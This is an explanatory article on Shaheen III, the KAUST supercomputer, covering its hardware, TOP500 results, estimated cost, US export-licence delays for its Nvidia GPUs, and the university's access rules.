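# Shaheen III, the supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology

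## The order for Shaheen III and its first half, 2022 to 2023

Shaheen III is the supercomputer of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a graduate research university that opened in 2009 in Thuwal, Saudi Arabia. The university owns it and runs it through its Supercomputing Core Laboratory (KSL). Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker, built it from its Cray EX line. According to KAUST's *Shaheen III Supercomputer*, it has two parts, one with 4,608 computers that use ordinary processors and the other with 2,800 Nvidia modules that each join a processor to an AI chip. The part with ordinary processors was in place by November 2023. The university took over the Nvidia part in October 2025, under a US export licence.

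### How a supercomputer is built and measured

A supercomputer is a large number of computers, called nodes, working on one problem. A node usually has one or more processors and some memory on a single board, according to *Introduction to supercomputers*, a guide from KTH, Stockholm's technical university. The problems are too big for any one node to hold, so a fast network carries data between nodes. Shaheen III has a CPU partition and a GPU partition, each a group of identical nodes that the operators run as one part of the machine.

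A CPU, or central processing unit, is a computer's general-purpose processor. A large one has dozens of cores, each of which can run its own stream of instructions. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of much simpler arithmetic units that do the same operation on many numbers at once. Training a neural network consists largely of such work, as do many scientific simulations, though their code must first be rewritten for GPUs. The Nvidia module in Shaheen III, the GH200 superchip, has a fast link between a 72-core CPU named Grace and a Hopper-generation GPU of the same class as Nvidia's H100.

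Supercomputer speed is measured in petaflop/s. One petaflop/s is a million billion (10^15) arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. A machine's theoretical peak is the speed its chips would reach if they never waited for data, and its speed on a real calculation is lower. The usual test, High-Performance Linpack (HPL), times the solution of a very large system of linear equations. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* require a standard step-by-step elimination of the unknowns, which takes about (2/3)n³ operations for n equations. They also require full 64-bit arithmetic and rule out programs that find a rough answer at lower precision and then refine it.

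TOP500 lists the CPU partition of Shaheen III with an n of 10,898,196 and a speed of 35.66 petaflop/s. Two thirds of n³ is about 8.6 × 10^20 operations, so the run must have taken about 6.7 hours. The table of coefficients alone, at eight bytes a number, would have filled about 0.95 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), a little over half of what the partition has.

TOP500 lists the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners submit an HPL result. It has come out twice a year since June 1993, according to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its compilers write that an HPL result does not reflect a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can". For example, the CPU partition reached 0.65 petaflop/s on HPCG, less than 2 per cent of its HPL speed. HPCG is a companion test that spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory, as many simulations do.

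Nvidia's GPUs for Shaheen III came to need an export licence, which is a government's permission for a specific export transaction. Only a small share of American exports need one, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*, and for most of those the exporter applies to either the State Department or the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A licence can carry conditions on who may use the goods and for what.

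### Shaheen I and Shaheen II

KAUST has had a supercomputer since the year it opened. The first was an IBM Blue Gene/P named Shaheen, Arabic for peregrine falcon, as insideHPC's *KAUST Empowers Researchers to Think Big* (2016) recounts. It ranked 14th when it entered the TOP500 in June 2009. Its speed barely changed while newer machines overtook it, and by June 2015 it ranked 411th.

Its successor, Shaheen II, was a Cray XC40 with 6,174 nodes and no GPUs. It reached 5.54 petaflop/s on HPL, which made it the seventh fastest machine in the world in July 2015, according to KAUST's *Shaheen II*. Researchers used about eight billion core-hours (one core working for one hour) on it across 700 projects. KSL switched it off on 25 April 2024, according to KAUST's *Migration from Shaheen II (Cray XC40) to Shaheen III (HPE Cray EX)*. HPE had by then bought Cray, so Shaheen III came from the same line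 of machines as Shaheen II.

| | Shaheen I | Shaheen II | Shaheen III, CPU partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | IBM Blue Gene/P | Cray XC40 | HPE Cray EX |
| Installed | 2009 | 2015 | 2023 |
| Cores | 65,536 | 197,568 | 884,736 |
| HPL speed (petaflop/s) | 0.19 | 5.54 | 35.66 |
| Power (megawatts) | 0.5 | up to 3.1 | 5.3 |
| HPL speed per watt (billion operations per second) | 0.4 | 1.8 | 6.7 |

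### Why KAUST wanted one machine

By the early 2020s the university was running simulations on Shaheen II and AI work on Ibex, a smaller cluster of mixed hardware. In *HPC / AI Activities at KAUST & the Middle East* (2023), Jysoo Lee, who directed the university's research computing facilities, wrote that the replacement had to handle the simulations from Shaheen II, the AI jobs from Ibex, and "hybrid" work that draws on both. The replacement was to be a "single unified system" with a CPU partition and a GPU partition, and KAUST set its performance requirements in terms of real applications.

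Lee did not give an example of the hybrid case, but a climate group might run a slow, detailed model of the atmosphere, then train a neural network on the output to produce similar results with far less computation. With one network and shared storage, the group would not have to copy very large files between two separate machines. KAUST (2023) similarly described the intended mixture as simulation from differential equations, emulation from statistics, and machine learning from neural networks.

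There was also demand from users. When it announced the order, KAUST said that more than half of its faculty, students and researchers used its supercomputing resources, along with people from more than 20 outside organisations in the kingdom. The research subjects it named for the new machine were mostly the same as for Shaheen II: clean combustion, Red Sea ecosystems, climate, the Arabian tectonic plate, solar materials and oil recovery. With the GPUs, KAUST added a programme in AI itself, from deep learning to language processing. The Next Platform, a trade publication, described this "robust adoption of acceleration" as the main change from Shaheen II.

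### The order, and what stood in November 2023

HPE announced the order on 26 September 2022. It was for 4,608 CPU nodes and 704 GPU nodes with four Grace Hopper superchips each, for a total of 2,816 superchips. (Later specifications list 700 GPU nodes and 2,800 superchips.) HPE and KAUST expected about 100 petaflop/s and said the machine would be 20 times faster than Shaheen II and fully operational in 2023.

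| | Announced in September 2022 | In place in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU nodes | 4,608 | 4,608 |
| GPU nodes | 704, with four superchips each | none |
| Speed | about 100 petaflop/s | 35.66 petaflop/s on HPL |
| Against Shaheen II | 20 times faster | about six times faster |

The announcement did not specify a benchmark for the 100 petaflop/s figure. If it was HPL, Shaheen III would be closer to 18 than 20 times as fast as Shaheen II, and the GPUs would have to supply about 64 of the 100 petaflop/s. The missing GPU half of the order was therefore the larger half by speed. It also contained nearly everything new about the machine, since the CPU partition by itself was a bigger Shaheen II.

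The CPU partition alone ranked 20th in the world in November 2023, and KAUST could fairly call it the most powerful computer in the Middle East. The university's announcement that month described it as a "first phase" and no longer mentioned a 20-fold speedup. The schedule had already changed by 7 September 2023, when Lee said in a talk that the CPU partition would arrive in 2023 and the GPUs in 2024. The GPUs were later delayed again, for reasons related to US export controls.

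### The CPU partition

The partition fills 18 cabinets. Each holds 256 nodes, according to the network plan in KAUST's *Shaheen III HPC 101* (2025), for a total of 4,608. In 2022, HPE and KAUST both wrote mistakenly that each cabinet would contain 4,608 nodes, and The Next Platform repeated the error.

Every node has two 96-core AMD EPYC 9654 processors, from the generation AMD code-named Genoa, which gives 192 cores a node and 884,736 in all. TOP500 lists 877,824 cores for the HPL run, equal to 4,572 nodes, so 36 nodes seem not to have been used. The run reached 90 per cent of the theoretical peak of 39.61 petaflop/s.

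Each node has 384 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as a node of Shaheen II. But it also has six times as many cores, so the memory per core fell from four gigabytes to two. A program that gave each core its own large block of data on the old machine may have to share data among cores on the new one, or leave some cores idle. Users also had to recompile their own software for the new processors.

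The network is HPE's Slingshot-11. According to KAUST's *Shaheen III HPC Training* (2025), each link has a capacity of 200 gigabits per second, and the network has a "dragonfly" layout, in which nodes form groups and every group has direct links to every other. For the CPU nodes, a group is one cabinet. A message needs at most three hops: one inside its own group, one to the destination group, and one inside that group. The longest route takes up to 2.6 microseconds. In a typical simulation, each node works on one patch of, say, the atmosphere and exchanges values with the neighbouring patches at every time step. Short routes matter because the slowest exchange holds up all the rest.

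Shaheen III has two storage systems. "Scratch", for data that running jobs need, has 32 petabytes. About 25 are on hard disks that can be read at 330 gigabytes per second. Most of the remainder is flash memory, which is more than ten times as fast, and a small section is for jobs that open huge numbers of tiny files. KSL deletes scratch files that nobody has touched for 60 days. "Project" storage keeps results for longer and now holds 57 petabytes, according to KAUST's *Shaheen III CPU Partition* (2026), a leaflet for users. It began as the project storage of Shaheen II, which KSL moved across and later enlarged. The plan in the 2022 order was for 50 petabytes of additional capacity.

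A closed liquid loop cools the cabinets, which draw up to 5.3 megawatts. KAUST counts use of the partition from February 2024, so the old and new machines ran side by side for about two months.

### What it cost

KAUST and HPE gave no contract price for Shaheen III in September 2022 and appear never to have published one. Cray, by contrast, immediately valued its contract for the previous machine, Shaheen II, at more than $80 million, including several years of service and support, according to insideHPC's *KAUST to Acquire Cray XC40* (2014).

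The closest figure comes from press reports and covers only chips. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Report Saudi Arabia acquires 3000 Nvidia GPUs UAE buys thousands*, the Financial Times reported in August 2023 that the Saudi government had bought at least 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips through KAUST, each worth around $40,000, for delivery by the end of the year. The New Arab's *Saudi Arabia and UAE secure Nvidia GPUs in race to build* and MEED's *Saudi Arabia and UAE acquire Nvidia chips* (2023) both put the total at $120 million. Data Center Dynamics added, apparently as a separate matter, that KAUST was building Shaheen III with "700 Grace Hoppers".

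The 3,000 H100s and the 700 superchips for the supercomputer may well be one order, counted once by chips and once by nodes, although the literal wording describes two purchases. Shaheen III has 700 GPU nodes with four superchips each, for a total of 2,800, which is close to 3,000. Each superchip has an H100-class GPU, and KAUST's training material of February 2025 described the partition as "700 Nodes 2800 H100 GPUs". The buyer and the delivery date also match.

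This is an inference, and no statement from KAUST, Nvidia or HPE confirms it. The words "at least" are evidence against it, because both 2,800 and the original order's 2,816 are below 3,000. The newspaper's account would also fit a separate Saudi purchase of H100s made through the university and installed in another machine. A single order seems more likely, but the evidence does not support adding the two figures together or quoting $120 million as the price of Shaheen III.

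If it was one order, 2,800 chips at $40,000 each would come to $112 million. This is a rough estimate even for the chips alone, because the $40,000 was a reported value for an H100, whereas a GH200 also contains a CPU and its memory, and large buyers often negotiate a discount.

As a rule of thumb for the cost of a working cluster, *Estimation*, by the research group Epoch AI, multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 for the rest of the server, by 1.23 for the network between servers, and by 0.85 for the discount. Applied to $112 million, that gives about $192 million. The first factor is too high for a superchip that already includes its CPU. Dropping it gives about $117 million, which is certainly too low. The hardware of the GPU partition might therefore have cost between $117 million and $192 million, if the $40,000 figure is right.

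This does not cover the CPU partition, which has 9,216 AMD processors and 1.77 petabytes of memory, or that partition's share of the network. It also leaves out the storage, the building, the cooling plant, electricity and whatever HPE charges for support. Running at full load all year, the CPU partition alone would use about 46 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

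## US export controls and the arrival of the GPUs, 2023 to 2026

In October 2022, eleven days after HPE announced the order for Shaheen III, BIS issued its first general rule on exports of advanced AI chips. The rule targeted China and did not affect Shaheen III for most of a year.

### The licence requirement

In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required licences for some sales of its A100 and H100 chips to certain Middle Eastern countries, which it did not name. The title of Shilov's *U.S. Bans Sales of Nvidia's H100, A100 GPUs to Middle East* overstates the restriction, since exporters could still obtain licences. *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips*, a Financial Times article by Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues (October 2023), said that the Biden administration had "stopped short of blocking exports to the Middle East".

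Within weeks, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a general licence requirement, which took effect on 17 November. It extended the requirement for advanced chips to three groups of countries in the US export regulations: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes). Saudi Arabia is in D:4 and China is in D:5. The rule also covers computers that contain the chips, so it applied to the finished machine KAUST was buying from HPE.

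Under the same rule, BIS would presume denial for buyers in D:5 countries and approval for buyers in the other countries, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in a D:5 country or Macau. KAUST is a Saudi university with no Chinese parent, so on paper it qualified for the presumption of approval, but this did not guarantee a quick decision. According to a 2024 Bloomberg report, carried by AJOT as *US is slowing AI chip exports to Middle East by Nvidia, AMD*, US officials delayed licence applications or left them unanswered, paying particular attention to large orders from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

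In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers and would have limited how many advanced chips most of them, including Saudi Arabia, could buy. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect and just before the president's tour of the Gulf. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, told an investment forum in Riyadh that the spread of American technology was no risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia, according to Economy Middle East's *U.S. seeks stronger tech ties with Saudi Arabia, Middle East partners*.

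Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that, even after the withdrawal, the earlier rules still required government approval for every sale of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia, and approvals came slowly. KAUST took over its GPUs a month before the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced a much larger licence for Humain, the kingdom's state-owned AI company. In July 2026 the department lifted the approval requirement for the Emirates but kept it for Saudi Arabia.

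### Two years late

| Date | Status of the GPU partition |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | HPE and KAUST expect the whole machine to be in operation in 2023 |
| September 2023 | KAUST expects the GPUs in 2024 |
| October 2023 | KAUST has not yet received them |
| April 2024 | The US government is still reviewing the export licence |
| October 2025 | KAUST accepts the GPUs from HPE and becomes their owner |
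| Early 2026 | Planned start of use by researchers |

The October 2025 handover took place "in full compliance with the export license conditions", according to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer* (2025). KAUST, HPE and BIS do not appear to have published the dates of the licence application, the licence or the shipment. HPE probably applied for the licence, because it held the contract and had chosen Nvidia's chips for it.

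The licence must have come between April 2024, when the review was still open, and October 2025. The GPUs must have shipped some time before the handover, because a customer accepts a supercomputer only after the supplier has installed it and run the agreed tests, which takes at least weeks for a machine of this size.

There is direct evidence that the export controls caused part of the delay. In April 2024 the New York Times reported that a US review was holding up the chip order, in an article that the Ghanaian Times reprinted in *'To the Future'*. HPE could not deliver the chips without a licence, even if other factors also contributed to the delay.

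The earlier delay, from 2023 to 2024, is harder to explain, and no source gives a reason for it. Lee gave the new date about a week after Nvidia disclosed the narrower requirement, but more than a month before the general rule came out. A shortage could account for all of the delay, since the GH200 was new in 2023 and demand for Nvidia's Hopper chips far exceeded what the company could make.

Supply is a poor explanation for most of the later delay. By June 2024 the TOP500 included Alps in Switzerland and Venado in the United States, both HPE Cray EX machines with thousands of GH200 superchips, so HPE could evidently build such systems. KAUST may have lost its place in the production queue while it waited for the licence, in which case both supply and the licence review contributed to the delay. It is not known how the 18 months after April 2024 were divided between the review, manufacture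 and installation.

### The dispute over Chinese ties

American officials worried more about who might use Shaheen III than about KAUST itself. KAUST had extensive links with China and was proud of them at the time of the order. In March 2023 its president, Tony Chan, led a delegation to Shenzhen and signed agreements on joint laboratories, technology transfer and talent exchanges. Saudi Gazette's *KAUST partnerships in China to accelerate knowledge, technology exchange* (2023) lists Shaheen III among the assets that the university brought to these partnerships. About 20 per cent of KAUST's students, 34 per cent of its postdoctoral researchers and 9 per cent of its faculty came from mainland China.

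One of the new partners, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, soon worked with KAUST on AceGPT, an AI language model designed mainly for Arabic. Jinchao Xu, an American-Chinese mathematician at KAUST, launched it in 2023 with the institute and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen.

Some of Xu's colleagues thought the university could lose its chips over this kind of work. One person told Kerr and colleagues that "many people involved have raised their concerns to leadership" about Chinese relationships "jeopardising the supercomputer". A KAUST employee said that Chinese universities supplied cheaper interns and students for routine jobs, including testing GPUs.

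KAUST replied that AceGPT was one professor's research project and had not run on Shaheen II. It also said that only its own system administrators and HPE's teams had physical and system-software access to Shaheen III. The American concern was about who could run programs on the computer rather than who maintained it, and on that the university cited only "strict, internationally compliant controls".

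The New York Times, in the article reprinted by the Ghanaian Times, found that more than a dozen KAUST students and staff were from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities with close military ties. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, urged the government to deny licences wherever the likely user was a Chinese actor affiliated with the People's Liberation Army. A White House official told the newspaper that the default policy was to share technology with Saudi Arabia, but that AI carried national security risks.

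The pseudonymous Masa Rick goes further in *China and the Middle East*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, suggesting that a way around US chip controls may be the greatest benefit China gets from working with Gulf universities. Rick offers little evidence, citing the chip orders and the number of Chinese researchers at KAUST but no instance of a Chinese laboratory using a Gulf university's chips. The article also treats the shipments as though they had already arrived. There is better evidence of evasion through commercial cloud services. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, points to Chinese firms that have used shell companies to rent advanced US chips this way. However, cloud providers may know little about their customers, whereas a university committee reviews each project.

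There is also a good case for KAUST's collaboration with Chinese scholars. Such collaboration is ordinary in science and engineering, and the results normally appear in journals that anyone can read. *How Saudi Arabia Bent China to Its Technoscientific Ambitions* (Al-Sudairi, Hai and Alahmad, 2023), a study cited by DW, traces KAUST's cooperation with institutions in mainland China to personal links formed on campus. Most academic collaboration starts this way. The study's main conclusion was that Saudi priorities were steering the relationship.

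KAUST has well over a thousand students, so the 20 per cent who come from mainland China number at least 200. The dozen or so students and staff from the Seven Sons are few by comparison, and a degree from one of those universities does not show that someone works for the Chinese military. Neither newspaper reported that anyone at KAUST had misused a computer on China's behalf.

This argument is stronger for knowledge than for computing time. A Chinese weapons laboratory can read a published paper whether or not the author has a Chinese colleague. But someone with an account on Shaheen III could run a calculation that would be impossible at home and never publish it, and BIS set out to control computing power. The risk therefore depends on who gets accounts and what they run, and the share of Chinese nationals on campus is weak evidence of either.

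KAUST's leadership changed its tone in late 2024. Edward Byrne, who had just succeeded Chan, signalled that the university would put US technology first and cut ties with China if they endangered its access to American chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. The head of Alat, a Saudi state-backed investment company, had made a similar promise in May.

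Byrne's statement was conditional and did not commit KAUST to ending any particular partnership. The university does not seem to have announced that it ended one. Byrne was also not speaking for the kingdom. Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that companies announced many deals for Chinese robotaxis, AI models and data centres at a technology fair in Riyadh in September 2026.

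### Who may use the CPU partition and Ibex

KAUST has had formal terms of use for as long as it has had supercomputers. The version history in *KAUST Supercomputing Laboratory HPC Systems Terms & Conditions of Usage* (Orme, Winfer and Olchowik, 2024) goes back to October 2009 and includes an update for Shaheen III on 25 September 2022, the day before HPE announced the order.

KAUST issued the next set of rules in October 2024, in its *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage*. They apply to the CPU partition and to Ibex, the older cluster that then did most of the university's GPU work.

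Projects on the CPU partition must fall within a long list of permitted fields, including desalination, clean combustion, crops, fluid dynamics, data science and nanoelectronics. Ibex users may do any research that university policy and export rules allow. These terms are looser than those of March 2024, which confined both machines to a shorter list of fields that did not mention AI.

Some work is off limits on both machines:

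- military, national security and intelligence work
- design, production, testing or use of conventional, nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons
- rockets and drones that could deliver such weapons
- certain nuclear fuel-cycle and heavy-water plants in countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The procedures allow access for authorised KAUST faculty, students and staff, and for organisations and nationals from countries in "Computer Tier" 1 or 3. These tiers come from older US rules on computer exports and are unrelated to those in the Diffusion Rule. Tier 3 includes China, Russia, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria are in neither tier. Chinese nationality therefore does not disqualify someone from using the CPU partition.

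KSL then checks users and organisations against the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several lists of parties under American trade restrictions. It excludes anyone on the list unless they appear only on the Unverified List, which is for parties whose legitimacy US officials could not confirm. The university's allocation committee may admit those parties after its lawyers approve.

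The Seven Sons are all on the US Entity List, which is part of the screening list, so none of them could open an account as an institution. But the check matches names, so a graduate of one of these universities who enrols at KAUST would pass unless US authorities had listed that person individually.

An outside group also has to complete more paperwork. Its organisation signs one application, each user submits another, and the project leader writes a proposal and then a progress report at least every three months. KAUST's *Production Project Proposal Shaheen III CPU*, the form in use from June 2025, has a space for each user's citizenship. Applicants must also disclose any weapons research, any export-controlled files they have received and any agreement to restrict participants by nationality. US export law largely exempts research that is open to all and meant for publication, but a project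 can lose that exemption if it restricts participants by nationality.

### The stricter rules for the GPUs

Access to the GPU partition is tighter. KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026), a leaflet for users, specifies separate login names that begin with "s-" and a 20-petabyte scratch store with encryption. The login procedure in KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU*, the online guide, goes as follows:

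1. A user who is off campus first connects to the university's private network.
2. The user opens a virtual desktop in a web browser, with a password and a second confirmation through an app.
3. From a terminal inside that desktop, the user logs in to a gateway computer.
4. From the gateway, the user logs in to the GPU partition and submits jobs.

A virtual desktop is a computer session that runs on the university's servers and sends the user little more than a picture of the screen. Administrators can typically stop users copying files out of the session, or record it when they do, although the guide does not describe how KAUST has configured its sessions. Encryption protects the data if someone removes a disk or reaches the storage by another route, but it does not protect against authorised users, who need to read the data to work.

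The guide also states that GPU access "is restricted when you are travelling to D:5 countries". This rule is based on location, so it would affect a Saudi professor at a conference in Shanghai but not a Chinese student working in Thuwal.

It is not publicly known whether KAUST also bars some users from the GPUs by nationality. The guide refers to a "GPU access policy", but the university does not appear to have released that policy or the text of its licence. For Shaheen III, the October 2024 procedures cover only the CPU partition. A ban on nationals of D:5 countries is possible. If the Chinese share of KAUST's research staff is still near its 2023 level, a ban would exclude a large part of the staff and be hard to keep secret. This is a reason to doubt that a ban exists, but it does not rule one out.

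KAUST's *Cloud Request on Orix* (2026) is an application form for access to a separate cloud service with 128 Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs. Only the university's own full-time staff, students and postdoctoral researchers may use them, after individual approval, and no project may involve outside collaborators, "whether formal or informal". KAUST logs and monitors all use. The form asks for each person's KAUST identity number but not their citizenship. This suggests that KAUST restricts access by affiliation, but the same rule may not apply to Shaheen III, whose GPUs are under a separate licence.

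The university also reviews purchases of GPUs by its researchers, down to single workstation cards, under KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure*.

### What the rules can prevent

The rules are best at stopping open or careless misuse. A blacklisted institute cannot get an account in its own name on the CPU partition, and the travel restriction makes it harder to use the GPUs from inside China.

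The GPU guide also limits each user to 64 GPUs, about 2 per cent of the partition, unless the user justifies a larger request and shows that the program runs well at that scale. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model in 2024. The same training would take about five years on 64 GPUs, or roughly six weeks on the whole partition. A job using the whole partition would be conspicuous.

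Smaller and better disguised work is much harder to catch. Research in a permitted field can have military uses. Lee describes a simulation on Shaheen II of air flowing around racing cars, and the same equations describe the air around a missile. Reviewers see the proposal and progress reports, and system logs typically record which program ran and for how long, but none of this reliably reveals what an experienced user wanted to know. KSL also cannot control what researchers remember when they leave, and someone who gets a trained AI model past the virtual desktop may be able to carry it out on a portable drive.

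Account sharing is another weak point. The October 2024 procedures forbid it, and the second login step makes it inconvenient. Still, someone in Thuwal could run a job for a friend in China and send back the results. The university can cancel an offender's access or dismiss them only if it finds out.

Washington's control comes from the export licence. Just Security notes that the limits on remote Chinese use of data centres in the Emirates were licence conditions, so they ended when the Emirates no longer needed licences. It expects Saudi Arabia to ask for the same exemption. If the kingdom gets it, KAUST could buy its next machine without such conditions. The conditions on Shaheen III might still apply, depending on the terms of its licence, which has not been published.

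## The GPU partition: design, speed and ranking, 2025 to 2026

The GPU partition fills seven cabinets, compared with 18 for the CPU partition. It is more than three times as fast on HPL and uses well under half the power.

### From one superchip to seven cabinets

In most GPU servers, the CPU and the GPU are separate parts with separate memories. Programs copy data between them over a PCI Express link, and the GPU often has to wait for the copy. Nvidia put the Grace CPU and the Hopper GPU on one module to shorten that wait. The link between them carries up to 900 gigabytes per second, about seven times as much as PCI Express of the same generation, and each chip can read the other's memory directly.

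Each superchip at KAUST has 95 gigabytes of usable GPU memory and 120 gigabytes of CPU memory. The GPU memory is about eight times as fast, so a program should keep the data it uses constantly there and the rest in CPU memory. For example, training a language model usually takes about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter (a number that the model learns). A model with eight billion parameters therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, which is too much for the GPU memory alone but fits in the combined 215 gigabytes. The model could be trained on a single superchip, though more slowly than with enough GPU memory.

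The Grace CPU uses the Arm instruction set, whereas the AMD processors in the CPU partition use x86. Users who move from the CPU partition to the GPU partition must therefore recompile their programs as well as adapt them for GPUs. KAUST advises researchers who find GPU programming difficult to switch to packages that others have already optimised.

Each node has four superchips, each blade (a tray that slides into the cabinet) holds two nodes, and each of the seven cabinets holds 50 blades. This gives a total of 2,800 superchips, with 201,600 CPU cores and about 266 terabytes of GPU memory.

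The network is the same Slingshot-11 dragonfly as in the CPU partition, but each superchip has its own port of 200 gigabits per second, for a total of 800 per node. Training needs this capacity because when many GPUs train one model, each works on different text, and they pool their corrections to the parameters after every step. For the eight-billion-parameter model, these corrections take up 16 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers. With a standard pooling method, each superchip would send about twice that amount, which takes a little over a second through its own port. If four superchips had to share one port, the transfer could take about five seconds.

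The partition drew 1,980 kilowatts during the HPL test, according to TOP500, or about 283 kilowatts per cabinet. Fans could not remove that much heat from so small a space, so coolant flows through plates attached to the chips. The power figure is approximate because it comes from a "Level 1" measurement, the least strict grade, which lets operators measure part of a machine and scale up the result.

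### The HPL result

The partition reached 122.8 petaflop/s on HPL, or about 43.9 teraflop/s for each of the 2,800 superchips.

The test probably used 2,816 superchips, slightly more than that. TOP500 counts a GPU's multiprocessors, its blocks of arithmetic units, as cores. A GH200 has 132 multiprocessors and 72 CPU cores, or 204 cores in all, so the listed total of 574,464 cores equals exactly 2,816 superchips. HPE's original order was for the same number. On that count, each superchip averaged 43.6 teraflop/s. KSL may have set aside the other 16 superchips, or four nodes, for logins or testing.

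The test reached 79 per cent of the 155.21 petaflop/s theoretical peak listed by TOP500. This percentage is also approximate, because TOP500 (2026) calculates peaks from advertised clock rates, while real chips speed up or slow down with heat and load. Nvidia rates the GPU at up to 67 teraflop/s for 64-bit matrix arithmetic, and the result was only about 65 per cent of the peak based on that figure.

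The system of equations had 8,003,584 unknowns, so solving it would have taken about 3.4 × 10^20 operations and some 46 minutes. Its table of coefficients would have filled about 512 terabytes, nearly twice the GPU memory of the whole partition. The run must therefore have kept much of the table in the CPUs' memory and moved it across the fast link as the GPUs needed it.

The result was almost twice the 64 petaflop/s or so that the GPUs needed to supply under the 2022 plan. The two partitions add up to 158 petaflop/s, about 29 times the speed of Shaheen II, so KAUST eventually got more than the 20-fold increase it had announced. (TOP500 ranks the partitions separately, and a single run across both would probably be slower than the sum.)

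The partition performs about 62 billion operations per second for each watt, nine times as many as the CPU partition. In November 2025 it ranked 18th on the Green500, a list of the most energy-efficient supercomputers, according to IT Brief UK.

The GPU partition's advantage over the CPU partition is much smaller on HPCG, a benchmark that depends mainly on memory speed. It reached 1.21 petaflop/s, which is 1 per cent of its HPL speed and 1.9 times the CPU partition's result. Many simulations will gain less from the GPUs than the HPL scores suggest.

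Several other HPE machines use the same superchip and network, so they are a good check on KAUST's results. The scores below come from TOP500 (2026), and the superchip counts are calculated from the listed core counts.

| Machine | Superchips | HPL (petaflop/s) | HPL per superchip (teraflop/s) | HPCG per superchip (teraflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,400 | 434.9 | 41.8 | 0.35 |
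| Discovery 6, ExxonMobil, US | 3,952 | 164.2 | 41.5 | 0.65 |
| Shaheen III, GPU partition | 2,816 | 122.8 | 43.6 | 0.43 |
| Daedalus, Greece | 2,016 | 85.7 | 42.5 | 0.56 |
| Helios, Poland | 440 | 19.1 | 43.5 | 0.60 |

The five machines' HPL results per superchip are within about 5 per cent of one another, with Shaheen III slightly ahead. Their HPCG results vary far more, probably because of differences in software and tuning, and Shaheen III is second from bottom.

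### Why a 64-bit test says little about AI

HPL uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Many simulations need that precision because rounding errors can build up over millions of time steps. Training a neural network involves a great many small, noisy corrections, so a little rounding error in each does no harm, and developers normally use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

Nvidia rates the Hopper GPU at about 989 teraflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly 15 times its 64-bit rate. Nvidia also advertises double that 16-bit speed, but only for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros in a set pattern, unlike those in ordinary training. The ratio of 16-bit to 64-bit speed differs widely between chips, so an HPL score cannot be converted into a speed for AI.

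In November 2025, CHIE-4, a machine owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, ranked one place above Shaheen III's GPU partition, with an HPL score of 135.4 petaflop/s, only 10 per cent higher. But its core count implies that it has 4,088 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, each of which Nvidia rates at about 2,250 teraflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so its capacity for training is more than three times that of Shaheen III. On a version of HPL that allows lower precision, CHIE-4 reached 3.3 exaflop/s (3,300 petaflop/s), according to StorageNewsletter's *SC25* (2025).

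The fastest machine on the 2026 lists, LineShine in Shenzhen, has no GPUs. Experts told Reuters, in *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), that its first place may reflect China's wish to show self-sufficiency more than the country's position in AI.

### Positions on the TOP500

| List | CPU partition | GPU partition |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 20th | not installed |
| June 2024 | 23rd | not installed |
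| November 2024 | 38th | not installed |
| June 2025 | between 38th and 64th | not installed |
| November 2025 | between 38th and 64th | 18th |
| June 2026 | 64th | 22nd |
| November 2026 | 66th to 69th (inferred) | 24th (inferred) |

The CPU partition's score never changed, and it fell 18 places in its first year on the list as faster machines joined.

KAUST lost the regional lead in November 2024 to Core42, an Abu Dhabi cloud company that is part of the AI group G42. Core42 entered a cluster of Nvidia H100s that scored 55.81 petaflop/s. By June 2025 it also had a machine with AMD GPUs at 54.12 petaflop/s, and Shaheen III had dropped to fourth in the region, behind an Israeli system, according to Middle East AI News' *Core42's HPC systems ranked 1 & 2 in the Middle East*. The H100 cluster's core count implies that it had about 1,270 GPUs, fewer than half the number KAUST was waiting for,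 but it outscored all 9,216 processors in KAUST's CPU partition.

The GPU partition regained the lead in November 2025, with more than twice the score of either Core42 machine, but the delay had kept KAUST out of the world's top ten. Its score of 122.8 petaflop/s would have ranked ninth in November 2023, just ahead of Nvidia's Eos at 121.4.

In June 2026 four more machines ranked ahead of the GPU partition, among them LineShine and HPC7, which belongs to the Italian oil company Eni. The November list changed little, with only 27 new systems, the fewest ever according to TOP500.

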